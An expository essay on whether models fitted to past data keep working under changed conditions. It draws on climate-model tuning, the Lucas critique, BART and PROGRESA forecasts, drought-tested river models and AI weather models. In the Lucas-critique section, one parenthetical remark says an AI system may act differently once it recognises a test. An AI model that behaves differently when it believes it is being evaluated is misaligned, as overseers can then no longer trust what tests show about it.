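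One such setting is the speed at which ice crystals fall. If they fall faster, the model has fewer ice clouds, so it absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. Modellers can try different speeds until the two flows balance. In *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012), a team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology described three versions of its model with different but plausible settings. The choice affected climate sensitivity less than the team had expected. The Science of Doom blog post *Models On and Off the Catwalk Part Four* (2014) quotes the team's warning that when tuning improves a model's performance, it is usually because the model's errors are compensating for each other.

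Centres disagree about whether to tune to past warming. In the survey, 35% rated it very important or decisive in developing their models, while 30% would not consider it at all. Hourdin and colleagues give the example of GFDL CM3, an American model that warmed too little over the twentieth century because aerosols changed its clouds in ways that strongly cooled the climate. After the model was finished, researchers found that they could get more realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size. But that size was smaller than observations supported, so the change made the model's clouds less realistic.

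Not every climate model that matches past warming was tuned to do so. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, notes that the warming from 1900 to 1999 in one generation of models ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C. That range is far too wide to result from precise tuning.

### The Max Planck model

The Hamburg institute later tuned a model openly to match past warming, and two of its modellers, Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), described the process in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*. The previous version of the model had a climate sensitivity of 3.5 °C and warmed more than the Earth had. The team corrected programming errors in it in 2013 and soon found that the corrected model had a sensitivity of about 7 °C. Low clouds over the tropical oceans were disappearing as the model warmed, which let in more sunlight and warmed it further.

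The team did not want to put the errors back, and at the time they had no way to add aerosol cooling that could hide the extra warming. They decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 °C, and discussed rejecting anything above 4 °C. They based the figure on their collective experience, not on a careful calculation of what would match the record.

Measuring sensitivity in the usual way takes weeks or months of computing, so they ran only the atmospheric part of the model, once with normal sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 °C warmer, and estimated the sensitivity from the change in the energy balance. The two runs took one night. The most effective setting was the one that controls how much surrounding air mixes into small tropical clouds as they rise. With little mixing, almost all the lasting cloud lay close to the sea, in a layer that dried out as the climate warmed. More mixing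 spread the cloud over a greater height, so less of it was lost with warming.

Other changes pushed the sensitivity back up to nearly 5 °C. When the team lowered it again, the model had too little sea ice and too little rain over tropical land, so they had to search for a compromise. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C. In 100 simulations of the period since 1850, its average warming followed the observed temperatures very closely.

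The model's match with past warming is weak evidence for it, since the team chose the sensitivity to get that match. The match could still have failed, because the team aimed for a sensitivity and did not adjust the model to each decade of the record. But it gives no independent support to a sensitivity near 3 °C. Someone who collects the sensitivities of many models and gives this one extra weight for matching past warming would be using the temperature record twice. Mauritsen and Roeckner add that they did not constrain the individual cloud processes, which may therefore differ from independent estimates even though the total is about right.

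The record is evidence against the version with a sensitivity of 7 °C. Using a much simpler model, Mauritsen and Roeckner calculated that this version would have warmed about 0.5 °C more than the Earth did. Strengthening the aerosol cooling from −0.65 to about −1.5 watts per square metre would have corrected the total, but the simulated climate would then have been too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse warming kept increasing, so the two could not cancel in every decade. The version might still have been consistent with the record if the geographical pattern of warming had temporarily held temperatures down. The case supports Mauritsen and Roeckner's view that matching past warming is a necessary but insufficient test for projections.

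They also found fewer high sensitivities among earlier models from around the world than they would expect by chance. Other centres may have discarded models like the 7 °C version without reporting it, but nobody knows how often this happened.

### Forecasts published before the event

Nobody can tune a model to an event that has not happened yet. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, it put a veil of sulphuric acid droplets high in the atmosphere. Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992), in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, used NASA's climate model to forecast the effect. They assumed the veil would be nearly twice as thick as the one from the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. The model predicted that cooling would begin in late 1991, peak in late 1992 and outweigh the warming from an El Niño. *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news report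 in the journal Science, put the predicted cooling at about half a degree.

Parker, Wilson and colleagues found in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* that the surface cooled by up to 0.5 °C for some months in mid-1992, roughly as predicted. The assumption about the veil was also good, since *Fire and Mud*, a USGS collection of research on the eruption, reports a forcing twice as strong as El Chichón's. But changes in the winds warmed the northern continents during the next two winters, and the model did not fully reproduce this warming.

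The result is better evidence than the same match from a model built today, because today's modellers already know what happened after Pinatubo erupted. But it mainly tests how quickly temperatures respond to a brief loss of sunlight. The eventual warming from carbon dioxide also depends on slower processes, such as the warming of the deep ocean, which two or three years of volcanic haze hardly affect.

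Forecasts of greenhouse warming take decades to test, but some are now old enough. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published from 1970 to 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four predicted too much and three predicted too little.

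Some of these projections went wrong because their authors had assumed the wrong emissions. Climate models don't try to predict emissions, so Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of forcing:

Implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in human-caused forcing)

The 3.7 is their figure for the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. Suppose a model predicts 0.9 °C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.5, and the world warms by 0.6 °C from an increase of 1.0. The temperature forecast was 50% too high, but the implied response to doubled carbon dioxide is 2.2 °C for both the model and the world, so the model's physics was right and the error came entirely from its emissions. With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

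The best-known example is the middle scenario that James Hansen's group published in 1988, which predicted about 54% too much warming. Forcing in the scenario grew 27% faster than it did in reality. The predicted warming per unit of forcing was therefore roughly 20% too high (1.54 / 1.27), which is within the margin of uncertainty.

That margin is fairly generous. Hausfather and colleagues counted a projection as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from observations included zero, and the actual forcing is uncertain, largely because of aerosols. They gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so the correction did not improve every projection.

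The correction also showed that some forecasts had succeeded by luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak, and the two mistakes cancelled. One projection from 1970 scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for its response to forcing. This makes the correction more convincing, because it did more than excuse bad forecasts.

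Another strength of the early projections is that modellers could not have tuned them to a warming trend that had barely begun. In the 1970s the temperature record showed little sign of global warming, and many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. Summarising the study for RealClimate (2019), its authors concluded that today's models are probably "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". But the models they tested are obsolete, so the success supports current models only to the extent that the old and new models share the same physics.

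The tested warming is also much smaller than the warming now projected. The world warmed by about 0.8 °C between 1970 and 2017. The IPCC's sixth assessment gives a best estimate of 2.7 °C above late-nineteenth-century temperatures by the end of this century if emissions are intermediate, and 4.4 °C if they are very high. About 0.3 °C of that warming had happened by 1970, so the tested warming is roughly a third of the projected warming after 1970 in the first case and a fifth in the second. Hausfather and colleagues' correction also assumes that warming stays proportional to forcing. They expect this to hold while forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean stays at about the same temperature, but the deep ocean will warm too over a century or more.

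## What must stay the same for a prediction to carry over

Every prediction about a changed system assumes that something stays the same. Hausfather and colleagues, for example, assumed that the ratio of warming to forcing would. A relationship is invariant if it still holds after the change whose effects we want to predict. It may hold after one change but not another, so calling it invariant makes little sense without specifying the change.

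### Haavelmo's car

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained the idea in 1944 with a car. Someone who drives it on a flat, dry road, pressing the throttle to different depths, can work out a very accurate relationship between throttle and top speed. That relationship is all a driver needs to hold a chosen speed on that road. But it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as part of the engine changes or the road begins to climb.

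Suppose that a certain throttle setting makes the engine push the car forward with a force of 800 newtons. The car stops accelerating when air resistance and gravity together push back just as hard:

Engine force = 0.5 × speed² + pull of the hill

A car reaches its top speed when the forces on it balance, whether the road is flat or sloped. On a flat road, gravity doesn't slow a 1,200-kilogram car, and its top speed is 40 metres per second. On an uphill slope of 1 in 20, gravity pulls the car back with about 600 newtons, and its top speed falls to 20 metres per second. Anyone relying on the flat-road measurements would still expect 40 on the slope.

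Haavelmo called a relationship autonomous to the extent that it would survive changes elsewhere in the system. The laws of thermodynamics and friction are highly autonomous in a car, because they describe how some parts work whatever the other parts are doing. The link between throttle and speed combines many such relationships, so a change in any one of them can break it. (A trend in AI progress is also a combination, of spending, chips and research methods among other things.)

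A relationship can hold for decades without being autonomous, simply because nobody has disturbed the things it depends on. Autonomy also concerns changes that could happen but do not appear in the record. Haavelmo made the same point about causes. A road's steepness can greatly affect a car's speed, but measurements taken only on flat roads will not show this effect.

He thought this regularly misled economists. They started with a theory containing many factors, found that a few were enough to fit the data, and discarded the rest. Later the simple relationship would break down, often because of a factor they had discarded. The usual protections against overfitting do not help here. The Akaike criterion penalises a model for each extra parameter, so with data from flat roads it favours a model that leaves out the hill.

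### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, economists were using large models fitted to post-war data to estimate what would happen if a government changed its policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that such simulations could in principle provide no useful information about the effects of alternative policies. He nevertheless praised the models' forecasts and expected them to improve.

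His argument, which economists call the Lucas critique, has four premises when written out in full:

1. The equations of an economic model summarise people's decisions about such things as how much to spend, produce or invest.
2. People make these decisions partly on the basis of what they expect to happen to incomes, prices and taxes.
3. Their expectations depend on how incomes, prices and taxes actually behave, and change when that behaviour changes.
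4. A new policy changes that behaviour.

It follows that a new policy changes the equations that economists were going to use to predict its effects. A falling ball does not revise its plans when somebody builds a taller tower, but a shopper may do so when the government announces a tax. (So may an AI system that recognises a test.)

The third premise is the most open to dispute, since people may be slow to notice a change. Lucas accepted that people would usually adapt slowly. He added that if a government changes course without announcing any pattern, outsiders can't predict how people will respond, because nobody knows what people will take the policy to be. He therefore thought economists could evaluate only policies that work as settled, well-understood rules.

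Lucas explained how the same models could forecast well by looking at what forecasters did in practice. They kept refitting their equations, and if an equation's recent forecasts had been too high or too low, they shifted its constant. They also ignored data from before 1947, which would have been valuable if the relationships had really been stable. Lucas described this as forecasting with parameters that drift at random. If a parameter typically moves by 0.1 each quarter, a forecaster who has just re-estimated it will be wrong by about 0.1 next quarter, about 0.5 after 25 quarters and about 1.0 after 100, with no upper limit. A model can therefore pass a test every quarter for years and still be useless for choosing a permanent policy.

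Expectations can greatly change how firms respond to a policy. Lucas compared investment tax credits of equal size that firms expected to last for different lengths of time. By his rough calculation, a credit that typically lasted one year and then disappeared for five would stimulate about 4.5 times as much investment as one firms believed to be permanent, because firms would hurry to use the temporary credit.

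### A perfect fit that the policy destroys

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economic models of the time implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

In Lucas's explanation, a seller who sees the price of their own goods rise can't tell at once whether customers want more of those goods or all prices are rising. The seller guesses that it is partly the former, and so produces more and hires more people. Inflation that everybody expected has no such effect. A simple version, with everything in per cent, is:

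Unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that inflation has moved up and down around 2% for many years and people have always expected 2%. Putting 2 in place of expected inflation gives

Unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

An economist who has never thought about expectations will find that this second equation fits the data exactly. If the economist holds out half of the years, the equation will fit those exactly too. According to the equation, 6% inflation lowers unemployment to 3%, so the government decides to keep inflation at 6% permanently.

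| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Actual unemployment | Fitted equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Policy begins | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| People start to adjust | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| People have adjusted | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Government gives up | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

At first the policy works as the equation predicts, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% while inflation remains at 6%. Lowering inflation to 2% then raises unemployment to 7% until expectations fall.

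The old data could not have revealed the problem because expected inflation never varied, so its effect could not be measured. Two equations that gave completely different predictions for the new policy fitted the old data equally well.

The 5 and the 0.5 in the first equation did carry over, however, while the unemployment that went with a given rate of inflation changed. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the record of a discussion among econometricians, one speaker makes the general point that the link between an old economic regime and a new one may be a parameter rather than the expected value of one quantity given another.

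Even the 0.5 might not survive. In Lucas's full model the strength of the effect is proportional to

Variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

This is the share of a surprising price rise that a sensible seller attributes to demand for their own goods. If both variances are 1, the share is a half. If the government's policy raises the variance of the general price level to 9, the share falls to a tenth, and surprise inflation has only a fifth of its previous effect.

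Lucas wrote that fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of his day, but not the adverse shift in the curve that followed. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues describe how the Keynesian economists whose models he was attacking dismissed his critique as a general principle with no relevance to practical work, and argued that their models' parameters had stayed stable through the 1970s.

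The Keynesians had a point, since Lucas's syllogism shows that the equations will change but not by how much. For a small adjustment to a familiar policy, the old equations may be good enough. But the stability of parameters through one decade is just another fact about the past, and does not show that they would stay the same under a different policy.

### Modelling tastes and technology

If fitted correlations can change with policy, one remedy is to model whatever produces them. Economists who followed Lucas looked for "deep" parameters that describe people's tastes and the available technology. Tastes include how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and technology includes how much a factory can make with a given number of workers. A central bank presumably doesn't alter either when it changes its interest rate. Economists can then use the deep parameters to recalculate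 how people would behave under a proposed policy. Models built this way are called structural. Central banks use large structural models called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the behaviour of a whole economy from the decisions of households and firms facing random shocks.

Few people had checked whether this remedy worked when Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested a set of small models that economists used to study monetary policy. Some of the models derived behaviour from people's plans for the future. Others only related the present to the past, which was the type Lucas had criticised. If the remedy worked, the forward-looking models should have been more stable when monetary policy changed. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some of them were less stable than the backward-looking models, which also fitted the data better.

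Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, let the parameters of a DSGE model of the United States drift over time, with the people in the model aware of the drift. They found strong evidence that the parameters had changed. Some of the changes were in the central bank's behaviour, as one would expect, but the parameters describing how firms and households set prices also changed, and did so together with inflation.

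Many such models use a shortcut introduced by the economist Guillermo Calvo, in which each firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its price in any quarter. If the chance is 25%, prices last four quarters on average. The 25% stands in for many decisions about whether a new price is worth the trouble, and it is worth the trouble more often when inflation is high. The parameter looks deep because of its place in the model, but it can change with conditions, as the relationship between throttle and speed does.

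A parameter that does describe tastes can also appear to drift if something else in the model is wrong. Estimation adjusts the parameter to make up for the error, and the adjustment needed may change under a new policy. Hurtado, in *DSGE models and the Lucas critique*, notes that earlier research had established this problem. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, argues that estimates of deep parameters are wrong from the start if people's plans conflict, because economists make those estimates on the assumption that everybody's plans are optimal and that prices make all the plans compatible.

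These findings give reason to doubt particular models and to test a parameter before calling it deep. They do not show that the fitted Phillips curve is a reliable guide to permanent inflation. Structural modelling at least requires economists to state what they assume will stay the same, so others can check it.

### The forecast for San Francisco's new railway

In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden used commuters' existing choices between cars and buses to forecast how many would ride BART, an electric railway under construction in the San Francisco area. He recalled in Access Magazine that his team forecast 6.3% of work trips and that the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%. Economists often cite the result as a triumph of structural modelling.

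The method gives each way of travelling a score, v, based on its cost, the time it takes and other features. The probability that a commuter chooses option i is then

P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vⱼ)

where the sum includes every available option. Suppose that exp(v) is 6 for driving and 2 for the bus. Three quarters of commuters drive and a quarter take the bus. To add a railway that scores the same as the bus, put another 2 in the sum: now 60% drive, 20% take the bus and 20% take the train.

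This calculation assumes that commuters value a minute or a dollar as they did before, and that the new railway does not change the ratio of drivers to bus passengers, which is 3 to 1 in both cases. The second assumption is doubtful, since a new train might take most of its passengers from the bus.

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) gives a less favourable account of the models' performance. Kenneth Train fitted a model to 771 workers surveyed before BART was available. According to the fitted model, they disliked a minute of walking as much as losing about 2.4 minutes' pay. Train then applied the model to a sample of workers surveyed after BART opened.

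| Share of work trips (%) | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to BART | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| Take a bus to BART | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Drive to BART | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| All BART | 12.3 | 6.8 |

The model predicted nearly twice as many BART passengers as there were, which was not much better than the official forecast. Train then removed walking to BART from the options, along with the four people who had chosen it, and recalculated. The predicted share for BART became 6.3% and the actual share 6.2%.

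Those are McFadden's figures to the decimal place. The celebrated forecast therefore appears to be the one left after Train removed the option the model predicted worst. Its close match to the outcome is partly luck in any case, because sampling error alone would be about one percentage point in a sample of about 635 workers (four people made up 0.63% of it).

Train looked for the cause of the failure. Two alternative models that dropped the doubtful assumption about ratios still predicted 35% and 22% too many public transport users, compared with 37% for the original, so that assumption was not the main problem. A model fitted after BART opened showed that commuters avoided walking to it for some reason other than time and cost. Train also suspected that the data understated the length of walks to bus stops. McFadden acknowledged in his article that the team had been partly "right for the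 wrong reasons" and had overestimated people's willingness to walk.

Still, the values commuters placed on time and money seem to have carried over reasonably well to the parts of the new system that resembled the old one. The model missed something about walking to BART that had not existed before, so data from before the railway could not have shown it, however closely the model fitted those data.

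### Predicting a school subsidy from families who never received it

A test in Mexico went better. In 1997 the government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families whose children attended at least 85% of school days. It randomly chose 320 of 506 rural villages to take part and used the other 186 as controls. Payments averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of a family's income.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility*, tried to predict the programme's effect by fitting their model only to families who had received no subsidy (those in the control villages, and those in the other villages before payments began). The data therefore contained no responses to a subsidy from which to extrapolate. But children in the villages could earn wages, which a family gave up by sending a child to school.

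A simplified example shows how differences in wages can be used to predict the effect of a subsidy. Suppose that parents earn 2,000 pesos, a child could earn 500, and the programme pays 200 for attending school. The family has 2,500 if the child works and 2,200 if the child studies. A second family with no subsidy, whose parents earn 2,200 and whose child could earn 300, faces a choice between the same two amounts. If the two families have similar tastes, the behaviour of the second predicts the behaviour of the first.

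Todd and Wolpin's actual model was much more elaborate. It followed parents' decisions year by year, including whether to have another child. They compared its predictions with the experimental difference between the two groups of villages and found a close match. The final version of the study appeared in 2006.

A peso must be worth the same to parents whether their child earns it or the government pays it. Parents might value the two differently if, for example, they feel that money for schooling belongs to the child. Another team studying PROGRESA let the two kinds of income have different effects, but needed data from after the payments began to do so. Todd and Wolpin had to assume that the effects were equal, and the success of their predictions supports that assumption.

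This is much better evidence than a good fit to the control villages would have been, because Todd and Wolpin fitted the model without using the experiment's results. But they finished the work several years after the payments began, when other researchers were already studying the programme's effects, so their position was rather like that of climate modellers who have seen the temperature record. The test also covers only the programme's early effects. Todd and Wolpin used the same model to estimate how a permanent subsidy would affect the number of children people have, but the experiment was too short to check that estimate.

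In 1982 an American firm offered a bonus to older employees who retired. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise fitted models to data from before the offer and compared the models' predictions with what the employees did. A structural model of the decision to retire predicted the response better than a purely statistical one. But when Keane and Wolpin forecast young men's later occupations, their structural model did better than a statistical model for white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar jobs.

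### The transport formula

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when a result from one population applies to another. Their simplest formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The asterisk marks the new population. do(x) means that somebody sets x deliberately, as in an experiment, rather than just observing it. The letter z stands for characteristics that differ between the populations, and the sum includes every value of z. The formula takes the effect of the action on each type of person in the original population and averages these effects using the proportions of each type in the new one.

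Suppose a region tests a school subsidy. With the subsidy, 90% of children who live near a school attend, and 60% of those who live far away. In this region 80% of children live near a school, so overall attendance is 84%. In another region only 30% live near one. If the attendance rate for each group is the same there, overall attendance would be 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%, not 84%.

The figure of 69% is correct only if children at a given distance would respond to the subsidy in the same way in both regions. This is the assumption that licenses the formula. Every difference between the populations that affects the response must be included in z. (For this version of the formula, the subsidy must also not change z, for instance by persuading families to move closer to a school.)

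A good fit to existing data cannot justify that assumption. The experiment provides the first term in the formula, and a survey of the second region provides the other, but neither includes any child from the second region who received the subsidy. Perhaps the first region has school buses and the second has none, so that only 30% of distant children there would attend with the subsidy. Overall attendance would then be 48%, yet every number collected so far would be the same. To judge whether the assumption is reasonable, people need to know something about how children get to school or to try the subsidy in the second region.

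When the new population is the same system at a later date, the prediction also requires a forecast of P\*(z), which can't be measured in advance. And the original data must include every relevant value of z. In the Phillips curve example, z is expected inflation, which was always 2% in the record. The effect of inflation on people who expected 6% was therefore never observed and can't be put into the formula.

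### Physical laws and parametrisations

The conservation laws and the laws of thermodynamics in a climate model are highly autonomous, meaning that they continue to hold under a wide range of changes to the system. Thermodynamics implies that air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and physicists can check this in a laboratory at temperatures the Earth has not yet reached.

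Parametrisations have a weaker claim to invariance. A climate model divides the air into boxes that may be a hundred kilometres wide, and clouds are usually much smaller than that. One formula that modellers have used to estimate how much of a box is cloudy is

Cloudy fraction = 1 − √((1 − H) / (1 − T))

where H is the average relative humidity in the box and T is the threshold at which clouds begin to form. Water condenses when the relative humidity reaches 100%, but some parts of the box are damper than others, so clouds appear before the average gets that high. With a threshold of 80% and an average humidity of 90%, the formula makes 29% of the box cloudy. Lowering the threshold to 75% raises this to 37%.

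The threshold summarizes how unevenly moisture is spread through the air in the box, which depends on winds, rising currents and the shape of the land below. A value that produces realistic clouds today will keep doing so only if that unevenness stays about the same, and warming might change it. The threshold would then fail for the same reason as the flat-road measurements of the car, though the law governing condensation would still hold.

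A climate prediction usually depends on relationships of both kinds. If carbon dioxide doubled and only the temperature changed in response, the physics of radiation gives a warming of about 1.2 °C. The rest of the predicted warming comes from feedbacks. The predicted increase in water vapour, a greenhouse gas, follows fairly closely from thermodynamics, but the predicted response of clouds depends heavily on parametrisations. The case for substantial warming is therefore much stronger than the case for any exact figure.

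## Testing a model under conditions unlike those it was fitted to

Nobody can measure the clouds of a future climate, but records of the past often contain contrasting conditions, such as wet and dry decades. A modeller can tune a model to one kind and test it on the other. This is usually a harder test than ordinary held-out data.

### River models in wet and dry years

A rainfall-runoff model calculates a river's flow from the rain that falls on its catchment, the land that drains into it. Hydrologists tune these models to past flow measurements, then use them for tasks that vary widely in difficulty, from filling a gap in a record to estimating how much water a city will have after the climate changes.

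Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, argued that a harder task calls for a harder test, and set out four levels:

| Test | Tune the model on | Test it on | Suitable for predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | Part of a river's record | Another part of the record | The same river in similar conditions |
| Proxy-basin | One catchment | A neighbouring catchment | A river that nobody has measured |
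| Differential split-sample | Wet years | Dry years, or the reverse | The same river in a changed climate |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Wet years in one catchment | Dry years in another, or the reverse | An unmeasured river in a changed climate |

Hydrologists who expect a drier climate should care most about how a model tuned on wet years performs in dry ones. Klemeš claimed no originality for his scheme for such tests and called its power modest, since passing is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. More than twenty years later, most hydrologists still used only the ordinary split-sample test. *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* was one of the few studies to apply Klemeš's approach more fully, using three models and three catchments in Zimbabwe.

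The Millennium Drought, a long dry period in south-eastern Australia from about 1997 to 2008, later made a severe test possible. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012) ran three models on 216 catchments there. They tuned each model to one ten-year stretch of the record, tested it on another, and repeated this for every possible pair of stretches. The more the rainfall differed between the two stretches, the worse the models did. But the loss of accuracy varied greatly between catchments, for reasons nobody could explain.

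Saft, Peel and colleagues provided a large part of the explanation in *Bias in streamflow projections due to climate-induced shifts in catchment response*. They tuned six widely used models, with between 4 and 18 adjustable settings, to records from 124 catchments that had no major reservoirs or irrigation schemes. They used all the years outside the drought, which typically outnumbered the drought years several times over and included some shorter dry spells. They then tested the models on the drought, which lasted at least seven years in every catchment. Separately, they checked whether a given amount of annual rain had produced a different amount of runoff during the drought than before it.

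The models overestimated the river's flow by less than 10% on average where this relationship had stayed the same, but by 93% where it had clearly shifted. The droughts were no more severe in the shifted catchments, but the land differed in characteristics such as slope, tree cover and how dry the climate had been to begin with.

A fairly small change in the land can cause an error of this size. Suppose soil and plants take the first 500 millimetres of a year's rain, and half of the rest reaches the river. A wet year with 900 millimetres then gives 200 millimetres of runoff, and a dry year with 600 gives 50. If soil and plants start to take the first 550 millimetres, the dry year gives only 25, but a model fitted before the change still predicts 50, which is 100% too high. In the wet year its prediction is only 14% too high. Hydrologists have suggested that the observed shift occurred because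 groundwater fell and lost contact with the soil above it, but Saft and colleagues considered the cause unclear. In many catchments the shift lasted for years after the rain returned.

The contrast between the two groups follows partly from how they were defined. Saft and colleagues used the drought data to identify which catchments had shifted, and a model tuned to the old relationship is bound to go wrong where that relationship has changed. The result for the other catchments is more informative, because it shows that the models could still work through seven dry years as long as the land kept responding in the same way. A forecaster would need to know beforehand which catchments would shift. Drier catchments were more likely to shift, but dryness is only a rough guide.

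Agreement between the models was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In the great majority of the shifted catchments, the real flow was lower than all six models had predicted. Their average forecasts across the shifted catchments lay within about 30% of the six-model mean, a range that a water planner might reasonably have taken as the uncertainty.

A failed test can also mislead. Hydrologists later searched much more widely for settings of five models in 86 Australian catchments, and found that many models that had failed a wet-to-dry test had other settings that looked promising in both climates. The test had ruled out only the settings that best fit the wet years, so the models' equations may have been sound. But this doesn't help anyone forecasting before a drought, because identifying the better settings took data from the dry years.

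### How an ice age tests a model of today's climate

Thermometer records contain no climate change as large as those now projected, so climate modellers look further back. At the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. The air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 284 before industrialisation. Indirect evidence, such as the chemistry of shells in sea-floor mud, suggests that the world was about 5.6 °C colder than before industrialisation (95% range 4.4 to 6.8 °C).

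To run the test, modellers take a model built for the present climate and give it the ice sheets, greenhouse gases and orbit of that time. Then they compare the cooling it produces with the cooling estimated from proxies.

The one-line climate model shows why this is useful. Suppose the forcing in the ice age was −8 watts per square metre, with a little over a quarter of it due to lower carbon dioxide and much of the rest due to sunlight reflected by ice. Model A, with a sensitivity of 1.5 °C, gives 3.1 °C of cooling, which is too little. Model B, with a sensitivity of 2.6 °C, gives 5.3 °C, which is well within the range. The ice age had no industrial aerosols, so the aerosol cooling that let Model B match today's temperatures does not affect this result.

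The ice-age forcing is uncertain, so an error in it could still partly offset an error in the model's sensitivity. But a model with a sensitivity of 5.6 °C would need a forcing of only −3.9, less than half the assumed value, to produce the right cooling.

### CESM2 and its clouds

CESM2, an American climate model, has a sensitivity of that size. The sensitivity of earlier versions ranged from 2 to 4 °C. CESM2 reproduced the warming of the twentieth century well and matched many present-day observations better than its predecessor. For example, it had a more realistic amount of liquid water in the clouds over the Southern Ocean.

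According to *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021), CESM2 simulated an ice age more than 11 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate, about twice the cooling estimated from proxies. The study attributed the excess to clouds, which reflected too much additional sunlight as the simulated world cooled. It concluded that the model's projections of future warming were probably too high as well. CESM2 also exaggerated the warmth of two hot periods, about 3 and 50 million years ago, so it seemed too sensitive in both colder and warmer climates.

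Researchers then looked for the fault by restoring the previous version's cloud formulas one at a time. They used a coarser grid and ran each ice-age simulation for only 100 years, so the cooling was not always complete.

| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Old formulas for turbulence and shallow clouds | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Old formula for droplets and ice inside clouds | 6.3 | 4.3 |
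| Old formula for how ice crystals start to form | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| New formulas, without a limit on ice crystals | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| New formulas, without the limit and with shorter time steps | 6.4 | 4.0 |

The limit in the last two rows was code left over from the earlier version. It capped the number of ice crystals in a cloud, and nobody had updated it when the new formula for forming crystals was added. The new formula could therefore add ice to a cloud without adding crystals, so the crystals grew too large and fell out too quickly, leaving too little ice in the clouds. When a cloud warms and its ice turns to droplets, it usually reflects more sunlight, which slows the warming. With too little ice to turn into droplets, this effect was probably too weak.

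Removing the limit gave some clouds about ten times as many crystals as observations support. The researchers therefore also shortened the time step in the cloud calculations from ten minutes to 75 seconds, which reduced the number of crystals and further weakened the excessive response.

After some minor tuning, the corrected model had a sensitivity of 3.9 °C, and its clouds responded about 20% less to aerosols. It still matched the warming of the twentieth century, as did the standard version, whose sensitivity was well above 4 °C. The corrected version simulated some features of today's clouds better than the standard one and others slightly worse, so observations of the present gave no clear reason to prefer it.

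The researchers chose these changes for their effect on the simulated ice age, so the corrected model's match with the ice age is no longer independent evidence for it. But the outdated limit was a mistake regardless of that effect, so correcting it is more convincing than an arbitrary adjustment would have been. The researchers estimated that the corrected model would eventually cool by about 7.3 °C, just outside the proxy range. They also held vegetation fixed. Letting it respond added more than 1 °C of cooling, but they did not know whether that was realistic, because the vegetation formulas were designed for the present climate.

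An ice age is also an imperfect guide to a warmer world. In most of these versions, clouds amplified the warming from doubled carbon dioxide more than they amplified the ice-age cooling. The two effects had a correlation of 0.95 across the versions, but all the versions shared most of their code, so the correlation may be weaker among models built by different teams.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

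This problem is sharper for neural networks, because many contain no physical laws and learn everything from examples. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had seen only weaker storms could forecast the strongest ones. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on the weather of 1979 to 2015. One version received all the data, while another received none of the category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, which have sustained winds above about 178 kilometres an hour. They then gave both versions the early stages of category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

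The two versions forecast the world's weather about equally well overall, but the version trained without strong storms could not accurately forecast the category 5 storms. Strong storms are so rare that they barely affect an average score over all weather, so a forecaster who relied on such a score would not have noticed the difference.

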